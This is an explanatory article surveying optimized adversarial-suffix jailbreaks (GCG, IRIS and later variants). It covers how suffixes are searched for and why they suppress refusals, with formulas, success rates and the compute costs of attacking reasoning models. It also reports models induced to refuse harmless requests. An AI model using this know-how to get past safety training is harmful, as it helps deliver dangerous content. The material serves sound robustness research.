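# Optimized Adversarial Suffixes Against Reasoning Language Models

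## What adversarial suffixes and reasoning models are

An adversarial suffix is a short string of text, often gibberish, that an automated search finds and an attacker adds to the end of a request to a language model. The suffix may get the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The best-known version dates from 2023, when chatbots answered without reasoning first. Since late 2024, developers have also released reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. It is hard to say whether suffixes still work on these models, partly because the published experiments cover different situations. Some reuse a suffix found on another model, and others run the search on the reasoning model itself.

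### Tokens, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of one recent family, gpt-oss, has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces the whole reply, and each new token depends on everything before it, including what the model has already written.

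This training teaches a model to continue text, but not which requests to turn down. So developers then add safety training, which typically tunes the model on human preferences and feedback from other AI models until it declines certain kinds of request. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get around safety training by rewriting a forbidden request in the hope of getting an on-topic answer.

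Many early jailbreaks used role play. A widely shared one called DAN gave the chatbot dense instructions for playing a character of that name. Other jailbreaks ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, or put the request into an encoding that safety training had probably never covered. None of these methods required special equipment. Wei and colleagues designed new attacks along the same lines, which succeeded on more than 96% of the requests they tried on models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

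An adversarial suffix is a run of tokens added after a request, which stays unchanged and in plain words. A program chooses the tokens only because it found them effective, and a reader can't see how they work, as they usually can with a role-play prompt. Producing a suffix takes computing time, while a person has to think up a role-play scenario.

### The 2023 attack

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search algorithm that later work on suffixes builds on. GCG replaces suffix tokens one at a time, using the model's gradients to estimate how a replacement would change the output. Similar attacks already existed for image classifiers, where tiny changes to a picture can flip the assigned label. Text had largely resisted such attacks because a token can't be adjusted slightly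 as a pixel can, only replaced with a different token. Earlier automatic searches had seldom broken safety-trained models reliably.

Zou and colleagues used GCG with 25 harmful requests and 20 adjustable tokens to search for a universal suffix for each model, meaning one that would work on many requests. On 100 new requests, the suffix for Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, succeeded 98% of the time, and the one for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 84%.

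The team was surprised that the suffixes transferred to other models. They optimized suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and sent them unchanged to commercial chatbots along with 388 harmful requests. By a generous measure, which counts an attack as successful if any one of four suffixes works, the paper's table gives success rates of 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for PaLM-2, 47.9% for Claude 1, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. (The paper's running text gives somewhat higher figures for the two GPT models.) A single short suffix succeeded at most 47.4% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% for requests with no suffix. Zou and colleagues suggested that the attacks may have worked on the GPT models partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

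These numbers are now out of date. The team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and the version of GPT-4 they tested was retired in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model generates text in two stages, which Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, set out clearly. First comes the reasoning trace, which depends on the input and on whatever the model has already written of the trace. An end-of-thinking marker closes it. The final answer then depends on the input and the trace together. If *x* stands for the input, *r* for the trace and *y* for the answer, the probability of a complete response is

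$$p(r, y \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r).$$

The same network computes both factors. There is no separate reasoning module that checks the input before an answering module sees it.

Models learn to write traces largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens the ones that score well. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a forerunner of R1 that was rewarded for correct final answers and proper use of the tags around the trace, with no constraint on the reasoning itself. Its traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. R1 itself had a later stage of training that covered safety. For this stage, DeepSeek-AI built a reward model from 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, and scored both the trace and the answer for harmful content.

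A handful of models recur in the experiments on suffixes:

- o1 is OpenAI's first reasoning model, from September 2024, when an early version came out as o1-preview. Its weights are not public. Users see a model-written summary in place of the raw trace, a choice that OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains.
- o3-mini is a smaller and cheaper model that OpenAI (2025) released in January 2025 through ChatGPT and its developer interface. Its weights are not public either, and OpenAI's usual practice is to hide the raw trace.
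- DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, appeared in January 2025 with public weights and a visible trace. The company also released distilled versions, which are smaller models that it trained to imitate R1's reasoning.
- QwQ-32B came from Alibaba's Qwen team in March 2025. It has 32.5 billion parameters, and Qwen's *QwQ-32B* page offers the weights for download. The trace is visible. Alibaba says that the model runs on consumer-grade hardware.
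- gpt-oss is a pair of models, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, that OpenAI released with public weights in August 2025. They show the full trace and have three settings for how long to reason.

Newer models have since replaced most of these. OpenAI withdrew o1-preview in July 2025 and scheduled o1 and o3-mini to shut down on October 23, 2026. By November 2026 it was directing users of o3, a later model in the same series, to its GPT-6 series. Developers cannot recall weights they have made public, so researchers can still run and attack DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and gpt-oss exactly as they were at release.

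### Two kinds of attack and how researchers score them

Public weights also matter because GCG needs gradients, which only someone with a model's weights can compute. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, therefore class it as a white-box attack, meaning one that requires this access. Anyone with enough hardware can mount one against gpt-oss or QwQ. Outsiders cannot do so against o1 or o3-mini, but they can search for a suffix on a model whose weights they have and send it unchanged to the closed one. This approach, called a transfer attack, relies on the two models sharing a weakness, so a failed attempt reveals little about whether the target has weaknesses of its own.

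The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it, for a harmful behavior *b* and *N* attack prompts, as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, b\big).$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is a prompt with the attack in place, and *f<sub>T</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)* is the model's output up to a limit of *T* tokens. The judge *c* returns 1 if that output exhibits the behavior and 0 otherwise. A judge can be a simple rule that looks for refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model, and the choice can change the result a good deal. For a reasoning model, researchers also have to specify whether the output includes the trace.

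The requests mostly come from shared collections. Zou and colleagues published AdvBench along with GCG. It contains 500 harmful instructions, where any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success, and 500 harmful strings that the attacker must get the model to reproduce exactly. HarmBench followed in 2024, after Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers and concluded that the results could not be compared. It has 510 behaviors, 400 in text and 110 with an image attached, and the team used the usage policies of four AI companies as a guide in choosing them. One hundred of the text behaviors come with a background passage that makes the request so specific that a search engine would be little help. HarmBench allows tuning on only 100 of its behaviors. Success rates on AdvBench and HarmBench are not directly comparable.

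### Why reasoning might defeat a suffix, and why it might not

Reasoning models may be harder to attack with adversarial suffixes because they don't have to commit to an answer as early as ordinary chatbots do. On an ordinary chatbot, GCG looks for a suffix that makes the reply open in agreement. The model then tends to continue in the same way because an abrupt reversal is unlikely text, as Wei and colleagues argue for hand-written jailbreaks. A reasoning model can generate hundreds or thousands of tokens between the suffix and the answer, while the harmful request remains in the input in plain words. At any point in this reasoning trace, the model can restate the request, identify it as forbidden and steer the answer toward a refusal.

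OpenAI made a broader version of this argument when it introduced o1. It reported that teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them made the model more robust. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark that mixes many types of jailbreak, o1-preview scored 0.84 and the non-reasoning GPT-4o scored 0.22, where higher is safer. That comparison is not specific to suffixes, and the two models differ in more than whether they reason. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect by varying how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini spent on reasoning. On many tasks with clear-cut rules, more reasoning meant fewer successful attacks. Harmful requests were a partial exception, since the rules about them are less clear-cut. The paper also lists conditions for any benefit. For example, the model must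 already know its safety rules, and extra reasoning only helps it apply them to unfamiliar cases.

The equation for the two stages gives a reason for doubt, because the input *x*, which includes the suffix, appears in both factors. The same network reads the suffix and writes the trace, so an attacker who can steer a reply with a suffix can presumably steer the trace as well. The model would then base its answer on the manipulated trace, with the suffix still in its input. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), which trained models to reason about safety, aimed GCG at the reasoning portion of the response on the expectation that the manipulated reasoning would influence the answer. Tan and colleagues ran GCG directly on the smaller gpt-oss model and concluded that reasoning alone may not be enough to block such attacks, especially when the request is for code. Their explanation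 is that the model's reasoning often consists of assessing whether a response would be harmful, and that harmful intent is harder to spot in a programming task.

Wu and colleagues point out that when users can read the reasoning trace, every extra token is another chance for harmful text to appear there, regardless of the final answer.

Neither argument settles much without experiments, and the two apply differently to each kind of attack. The optimistic argument applies fully to a suffix optimized on an ordinary chatbot, because that search did not involve a reasoning trace. A search on the reasoning model can take the trace into account, though this may make the optimization harder. Experiments need to test whether a suffix found on another model still works unchanged on a reasoning model, and whether a search on the reasoning model itself can find one that works.

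## How a suffix is found and why it stops a model from refusing

The search for a suffix works in much the same way whether the attacker plans to use it on the model used in the search or on a different one. GCG starts with filler tokens and swaps them out until the model is likely to begin its reply with an opening the attacker has chosen. The objective covers only that opening, so it doesn't by itself explain why a harmful answer tends to follow.

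### The objective

The attacker first writes a target string, which is an affirmative opening that repeats the request. Let *q* be the request, *s* the suffix and *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>H</sub>* the *H* tokens of the target string. Zou and colleagues define the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its reply with exactly these tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y_{1:H} \mid q, s) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log p(y_h \mid q, s, y_{<h}).$$

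Here *p* is the probability the model assigns, and *y*<sub>&lt;*h*</sub> stands for the target tokens before position *h*. The formula leaves out the fixed tokens of the chat format, which are also part of the input. A loss of 0 means the model is certain to begin its response with the target string, and a higher loss means it is less likely to. The search can change only *s*, while the request, the target string and the model's weights stay the same.

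A more direct objective would be to maximize the probability of a complete harmful answer. Zou and colleagues rejected it because a request has many acceptable answers, and because a suffix fitted to one text would be tied to one request. If the objective covers only the first token, a suffix could make an agreeable first word more likely by changing the subject. A target string that repeats the request reduces this risk.

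### One step of the search

To decide which token to replace, GCG treats each suffix token as a one-hot vector. This is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the place of the current token and a 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies this list by a table of numbers to get its internal input, so the software can compute how the loss would respond if any entry rose slightly. The result is a gradient, *g<sub>i</sub>*, with one entry for every token that could stand at position *i*. If the current token there is *u*, the predicted effect of replacing it with *v* is

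$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx g_{i,v} - g_{i,u}.$$

A single backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every token at every position. GCG shortlists the most promising replacements for each position, then draws a random batch of candidates from the shortlists, each differing from the current suffix in one token. It runs the model on every candidate to compute the exact loss and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss.

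As an invented example, suppose a suffix consists of three tokens, A, B and C, and has a loss of 2.40. The program uses the gradient to shortlist two replacements for each token: D and E for A, F and G for B, and H and J for C. It then samples four of these six replacements.

| Position | Replacement | Loss predicted from the gradient | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → D | 1.50 | 2.65 |
| 1 | A → E | 1.90 | 2.20 |
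| 2 | B → G | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| 3 | C → H | 1.80 | 2.30 |

D looked promising based on the gradient, but it raises the loss. G looked least promising of the four but has the lowest exact loss, so the suffix becomes A, G, C. The probability of the target string rises from about 9% (*e*<sup>−2.40</sup>) to about 16% (*e*<sup>−1.85</sup>). The program never tested F or J, either of which might have been better. It now computes a new gradient for A, G, C and starts again.

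In the 2023 experiments, each of the 20 positions had a shortlist of 256 tokens. The program tested 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, so it computed the exact loss 256,000 times for one suffix. To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues summed the gradients and losses over several requests. They began with one request and added the next only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all of them.

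### Why the gradient only suggests replacements

The gradient describes what happens when an entry in the one-hot list changes slightly. A real replacement moves one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, and the network's response isn't linear over a change that large, so GCG computes exact losses before choosing a replacement. It can't do this for every possible replacement, because with a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss's, 20 positions allow about four million at each step.

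The gradient used to propose candidates doesn't have to be exact. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni et al., 2026) replaced it with a linear regression's prediction from the model's internal activations, but still chose among candidates by exact loss. On HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 19.4% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 50.9% on Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 17.2% and 49.4% for true gradients. These differences are within the margin of error. A random suffix with no search succeeded 8.1% and 5.9% of the time, respectively, so the selection of candidates does matter.

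The search also works better when the program draws candidate replacements from all positions in the suffix, as GCG does. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, used the same kind of gradient but picked one position in advance at each step and tested replacements only there. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods using the same number of tests per step. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a universal suffix succeeded on 35% of new requests when found with AutoPrompt and 84% when found with GCG.

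GCG can still get stuck because it changes one token at a time. It may reach a suffix that no single replacement improves, even though changing two tokens together would. As published, the algorithm moves to the best candidate in the batch even if that candidate is worse than the current suffix, which occasionally lets it escape. But it keeps only that candidate and discards the rest. Different random draws therefore lead to suffixes of very different quality.

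A low loss doesn't guarantee a useful suffix. Zou and colleagues tracked how well their suffixes worked on other models during the search. Success rose during the first half of the run, then began to fall while the loss continued to level off, a sign that the suffix was becoming too specialized to the models it was optimized on.

### Why the opening matters so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly affects how a model begins its reply. They took harmful answers and compared, token by token, the probabilities from safety-trained Llama-2 and Gemma models with those from their base models. The probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than later on.

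The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can bring this product to zero by making the first token, *h*<sub>1</sub>, impossible without changing the second factor. The model then looks safe in ordinary use. But if something gets it past the first token, such as a suffix that makes an affirmative opening likely, the rest of the answer is as likely as it was before training.

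Qi and colleagues think that ordinary training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no practice recovering from one. Even a base model with no safety training can look safe if its reply opens with a refusal. When the team made Llama-2's base model begin its replies with a short apology and refusal, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

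Someone who controls the software running the model can write the first tokens of its reply, which is called prefilling. Prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer made Llama-2-7B-Chat continue harmfully 42.1% of the time. Ten tokens raised this to 51.5%, but going from 20 to 40 made almost no difference.

The team then trained the same model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests. This tested the explanation fairly directly, because it changed how deep the training went and little else. Success with five prefilled tokens dropped to 2.8%. GCG's success fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on a second set. The opening words therefore explain much of a suffix's effect. But GCG kept roughly 30% to 50% of its former success against a model on which prefilling rarely worked, which suggests that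 a suffix does more than supply those words.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow safety training in current models as an established problem, and proposes training a model to write an explicit assessment before it decides whether to answer.

### The refusal direction

Research on what happens inside the model helps explain the remainder. At every layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference:

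$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They did this for every layer and for each of the fixed tokens that follow the user's message, then kept the one difference that controlled refusal best on separate test instructions. To check that it actually causes refusals, they removed it. If **x** is an activation and **r̂** is the direction scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

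$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}.$$

Removing the direction at every layer and token largely stopped 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

An attacker who has a model's weights can build the same edit into them permanently, for less than $5 of computing on a 70-billion-parameter model. Such an attacker may therefore have little use for a suffix if they only want harmful answers. Suffixes are more useful against models whose weights are private, and for testing how reliably a model refuses when an attacker controls only the text.

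Arditi and colleagues then tested an effective adversarial suffix on 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B Chat refuses. They ran each instruction alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction was strongly active for the instructions alone and with the random suffix, but the adversarial suffix reduced its activation to about the level seen for harmless requests. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and with the adversarial suffix, the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. These results fit well with the removal experiments, but they come from one suffix on one small model, and the team describes the analysis as preliminary.

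It is also unclear whether the direction represents refusal itself or something like danger. Zou, Phan and colleagues found in *Representation Engineering* (2023) that suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. Later work suggests how both results can be right. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which a jailbreak could suppress a model's refusal direction while a separate harmfulness direction stayed active. The model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it, and might be able to act on that information later.

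There may also be more than one refusal direction. *Minionese* cites Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ. The directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for refusals over a missing ability or an unclear request. Steering a model along any of them had much the same effect, but removing one left other refusal components in place. A single direction is a useful approximation, but a suffix that suppresses it may leave other parts of the mechanism intact.

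### How a suffix captures attention

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studied the attention shift on a much larger scale. The team used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each from a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to get nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions and the strongest on 20% to 60%, and the team wanted to know what made the strong ones different.

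Researchers first located where the suffix acts. A chat program inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply. When they blocked attention from these tokens to the suffix, nearly all of 1,000 successful jailbreaks failed. The jailbreaks could have failed because the model no longer produced the affirmative opening, so they repeated the test with the opening already written. For most suffixes, the block still stopped more than 60% of the attacks. In a reverse test, they copied the attention output at the fixed tokens from a successful attack into a failed one on the same instruction, and most of the failures became successes.

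To measure how far a suffix takes over, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated its share of the attention output at the last fixed token before the reply. Let **Y** be that total output in a given layer and **Y**<sub>*i*</sub> the part that comes from token *i*. The suffix's dominance is

$$D_s = \frac{\big\langle \sum_{i \in s} \mathbf{Y}_i,\; \mathbf{Y} \big\rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{Y} \rVert^2}.$$

The shares of all tokens add up to 1, so a larger share for the suffix leaves less for the other tokens. GCG suffixes scored about one and a half times as high as other text added in the same place, including human-written jailbreak instructions. In some layers, the suffix accounted for nearly all of the output and the harmful instruction for almost none. The refusal mechanism presumably has little to respond to if the instruction barely reaches the point where the reply begins.

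Suffixes with higher dominance tended to work on more instructions. The correlation was moderate, at 0.55 in the layer where it was clearest, and the pattern held even among prompts that the model refused. To test whether the relationship is causal, the team changed the attention directly. Adding a reward for attention to the suffix during the search raised the average share of instructions on which a suffix works from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma-2-2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. It made less difference on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was already at 35.1%. The team also weakened the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the fixed tokens. This reduced the success rate of a set of attacks from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, while lowering scores on ordinary tasks by about two percentage points at most.

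All three models are small, and none of these experiments put a reasoning trace between the fixed tokens and the answer. But for ordinary chatbots, the explanations are consistent with each other. A suffix draws attention away from the request just before the reply starts, activation along the refusal direction stays low, the model starts by agreeing, and shallow safety training does little to stop the rest of the reply.

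### One suffix for every request

If suffixes work by switching off a general mechanism, a suffix found for one request should often work on others. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) found this in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. They ran GCG separately on each of 50 AdvBench requests, then tried each suffix on all 50, with Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the judge.

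| Model | Each suffix on its own request | Best single suffix on all 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 34% | 88% |
| Llama-3 | 2% | 18% |

Even a suffix picked at random from the 50 did better on average across all the requests than the suffixes did on the requests they were made for. Huang and colleagues point out that this couldn't happen if GCG were finding the best suffix for each request.

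They tested three explanations. Luck plays a part, since ten runs with different random seeds gave suffixes of widely varying quality. Some starting requests also reliably led to better suffixes than others. The third explanation is that the target string is a poor objective, and optimizing for it directly leads the search into dead ends.

The best-suffix figures are somewhat inflated, because the team chose the best suffix using the same 50 requests on which they report its score, and the highest of 50 scores is always partly due to luck. But luck is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 34% to 88%, and Zou and colleagues had already found a similar gap. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, their suffixes for individual requests succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 84% for their universal suffix.

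### Aiming at the refusal direction

To improve the objective, Huang and colleagues added the refusal direction to it. Their method, IRIS, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRIS}}(s) = -(1-\beta)\,\log p(y \mid q, s) \;+\; \beta \sum_{\mathbf{h}} \big(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{h}\big)^2.$$

The first term is GCG's loss. The second takes the activations **h** of the last input token at every layer, measures how far each one points along the refusal direction **r̂**, and adds up the squares. This sum is smallest when the direction is inactive. The weight *β* balances the two terms, and the team chose 0.75 after trying five values from 0 to 1. For the target *y*, they replaced the stock opening with what the model writes when the refusal direction is removed from its activations. That text is presumably easier for the model to produce.

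When each request had its own suffix, the attack on Llama-3 succeeded on 29 of 50 requests (58%), up from 1 (2%). With the stock opening it still succeeded on 50%, so the penalty on the refusal direction accounts for most of the gain. The suffixes also worked well on some models not used in the search, succeeding on 82% of requests on Vicuna and 90% on two versions of Mistral, but only 8% on Llama-2. Huang and colleagues also tried them on closed reasoning models.

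If plain GCG fails on a reasoning model, the failure alone doesn't show that reasoning protected it. Plain GCG also almost never works on Llama-3, which writes no reasoning trace, even though an attack with a better objective breaks that model more than half the time. Ben-Tov and colleagues also report a low average for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.1%. Ciosek and colleagues report only 5% on HarmBench and 0% on a second benchmark for Qwen3-4B, but that model can reason before it answers, so its results are weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots. A fair test of whether reasoning protects a model would need a similar model that doesn't reason, or a stronger attack.

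### Improvements to the search in 2026

Newer work has tried to fix both the objective and the search. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) divide the usual 500 steps into ten searches of 30 steps each, followed by 50 more steps on each of the four most promising suffixes. They pick those four by average loss, by how many of the 20 training requests have a low loss, and by how the suffix does on the hardest half. This guards against picking a suffix that does very well on easy requests and badly on the rest.

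With the same number of steps, success on 200 HarmBench requests rose from 43.7% to 78.7% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Running several searches accounts for only part of this increase. When the team used the new criteria only to choose which searches to continue, and picked the final suffix by average loss, success was 55.0%. On other models, with the number of steps fixed, success often peaked at around ten searches and then declined. The prompts in these tests also ask the model in plain words to begin with the target string, so the scores don't measure the effect of the optimized tokens alone.

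Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, went further than IRIS by dropping the target string and searching only for suffixes that suppress the refusal direction. They compared several versions on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Judged by a simple check for refusal phrases, the version that covers every layer and token did best, with a 91% success rate compared with 76% for GCG after 200 steps. But the HarmBench classifier, which checks for actual harmful content, put the two rates at 1% and 0%. The phrase check even gave a 39% success rate to requests with no suffix. The suffixes apparently stopped the model from using its standard refusals without getting it to do what the request asked. IRIS kept the target string alongside the penalty, which may be part of why it worked so much better, though the two studies also used different models and judges.

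Cakar and colleagues also made the search faster. They let each position in the suffix hold a blend of tokens, adjusted the blend with ordinary gradient methods, and gradually forced it toward a single token. This took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware, and scored somewhat higher on the phrase check. On Google's Gemma 3 models, the success rate on that check fell from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. The team had limited computing power, so a longer search might do better on the larger models.

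Scores from different studies are hard to compare. For plain GCG on Llama-2 chat models, they range from 0% in Cakar and colleagues' test with the HarmBench classifier to 88% for the best single suffix in Huang and colleagues' AdvBench test. Improvements are best judged within a single study, and many of the largest are on Llama-2, a model from 2023.

A new attack may not need its own search. In *SALSA*, Rajput and colleagues (2026) trained a small generative network on 1,686 GCG suffixes from a collection released by Ben-Tov and colleagues. The network produces new suffixes in about 0.04 seconds per prompt without seeing the request. These suffixes had success rates of 99% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% on GPT-4o, although none of the tested models had supplied training suffixes. Neither of these two models reasons before answering. The rates count a request as broken if any of several sampled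 suffixes works, so they can't be compared directly with results for a single suffix.

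## Why a reasoning trace makes the attack harder to optimize

On an ordinary chatbot, GCG can score a suffix without generating any text, because the score depends only on the request, the suffix and the target string, which the attacker already has. A reasoning model's answer also depends on its trace, which the attacker can't know in advance and which usually varies from run to run, even with the same suffix.

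### Adding up the possible traces

Many different traces can lead to a harmful answer. The overall probability of one is a sum over every trace *r* that the model might write for a request *q* with suffix *s*:

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid q, s) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid q, s)\; p(\text{harmful} \mid q, s, r).$$

Each term has the same two factors as the earlier formula for a single response. An attacker can use the suffix to raise either factor, making dangerous traces more common or making a harmful answer more likely after a given trace.

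Zou and colleagues defined GCG's loss for a target string that comes directly after the prompt, so one pass through the network gives the string's exact probability, with no need to sum over possible reasoning traces. On a reasoning model, the text directly after the prompt is the start of the trace, so an attacker who leaves the loss unchanged is optimizing the opening of the trace, perhaps without meaning to.

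Scoring the opening of the answer exactly would require a sum over every possible reasoning trace, which no one can compute. With gpt-oss's vocabulary, the number of possible 1,000-token sequences has more than 5,300 digits. Nearly all of them are nonsense that the model would never write, but there are still too many plausible ones to list, so the attacker has to estimate the sum from a sample of traces.

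The gradient also becomes less informative. Each token in a trace is a discrete choice, so a slight change to the suffix shifts the token probabilities but has no smooth effect on which token the model picks. An attacker can still compute how the suffix affects the answer with an existing trace held fixed, but that gradient leaves out how a different suffix would have changed the trace.

### What the search would cost

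A standard GCG search tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. These tests already take up most of its computing time, even though each is just one pass over a short text. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) calculate that the single reply GCG generates at the end of a run takes less than 0.01% of the computation.

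Suppose instead that every test needs a new trace of 1,000 tokens. The search then has to generate

$$512 \times 500 \times 1{,}000 = 256{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

to find one suffix for one request. By Beyer and colleagues' estimate, an ordinary GCG step takes as much arithmetic as generating 92 replies of 256 tokens, or about 23,600 tokens. A step with 512 new traces would need 512,000 tokens, roughly 22 times as many.

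This takes a lot of computation but is possible. NVIDIA reports 5,842 tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek-R1 on an industry benchmark, and Red Hat reports 5,777 for the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B on a single H100 GPU. At either speed, 256 million tokens would take about 12 GPU-hours. Both companies tuned their systems for the benchmark, so a typical research team would probably need longer. In a more careful search, using ten traces per candidate would take about 120 GPU-hours, and also testing every candidate on 25 requests would raise that to about 3,000.

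Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Copy to Think*, faced this problem with a different kind of attack. They hid optimized strings in code to disrupt a model's analysis of it, for example by making the model refuse a harmless task. Their target, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, tends to copy names from the code into its trace. They adapted GCG to find a string that would take effect once the model copied it.

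A search took about six hours on one GPU when it covered one user instruction and one fixed stretch of trace before the copied string. The team estimated that covering several stretches of trace would take 80 days, and covering several instructions as well would take more than 8,000 days, so they didn't complete either search. A better procedure might reduce these figures considerably, since the running time of theirs grows with the square of the number of cases. Even the six-hour version failed at two of its five goals, one of which was to make the model stop reasoning early.

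### What the attacker can aim at

An attacker can avoid some of this computation by choosing an easier objective. The table shows how many trace tokens each option involves, using the same round numbers and leaving out the gradient calculations. Reprocessing means running the model over an existing trace, which is faster than generating one because the model can handle all the tokens in parallel.

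| What the search scores | Trace tokens generated | Trace tokens reprocessed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the trace | 0 | 0 |
| Answer after one fixed trace | 1,000 | 256 million |
| Answer after a trace renewed at each step | 500,000 | 256 million |
| Answer after one new trace per candidate | 256 million | 0 |
| Answer averaged over ten new traces per candidate | 2.56 billion | 0 |

Optimizing a suffix to produce a target string at the start of the trace takes no more compute than attacking an ordinary chatbot. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* uses this approach on the grounds that optimizing through a full trace is infeasible. But the loss covers nothing after the target string, so the model may still recover.

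Some evidence suggests that the beginning of a trace has a lasting influence. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) examined what answer Qwen3-8B would give to a reasoning problem after only its first step. When that early answer was wrong, the final answer was more likely to be wrong too, at various difficulty levels. This is a correlation on problems that have correct answers, so it doesn't show how often a model recovers from a manipulated opening when the request is harmful.

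Even ordinary chatbots sometimes begin the reply an attacker wants and then finish it harmlessly. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) shows a case in which GCG found a suffix that gave the target string a probability above 60% on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model still completed the reply harmlessly. The paper calls the usual objective inconsistent, because improving the loss doesn't necessarily make the attack more successful. A long reasoning trace creates more opportunities for the loss and the attack's success to diverge.

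The attacker can instead target the answer by generating one trace, *r*<sub>0</sub>, and holding it fixed. The loss is then −log *p*(*y* | *q*, *s*, *r*<sub>0</sub>), where *y* is the target opening of the answer. This is easy to calculate, but the model must reprocess the whole trace for each candidate suffix because the trace comes after the suffix. Because *r*<sub>0</sub> was generated with an earlier suffix, the final suffix may be well optimized for a trace that the model no longer writes.

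One remedy is to make the fixed trace likely as well. Any single trace contributes one term to the sum, so

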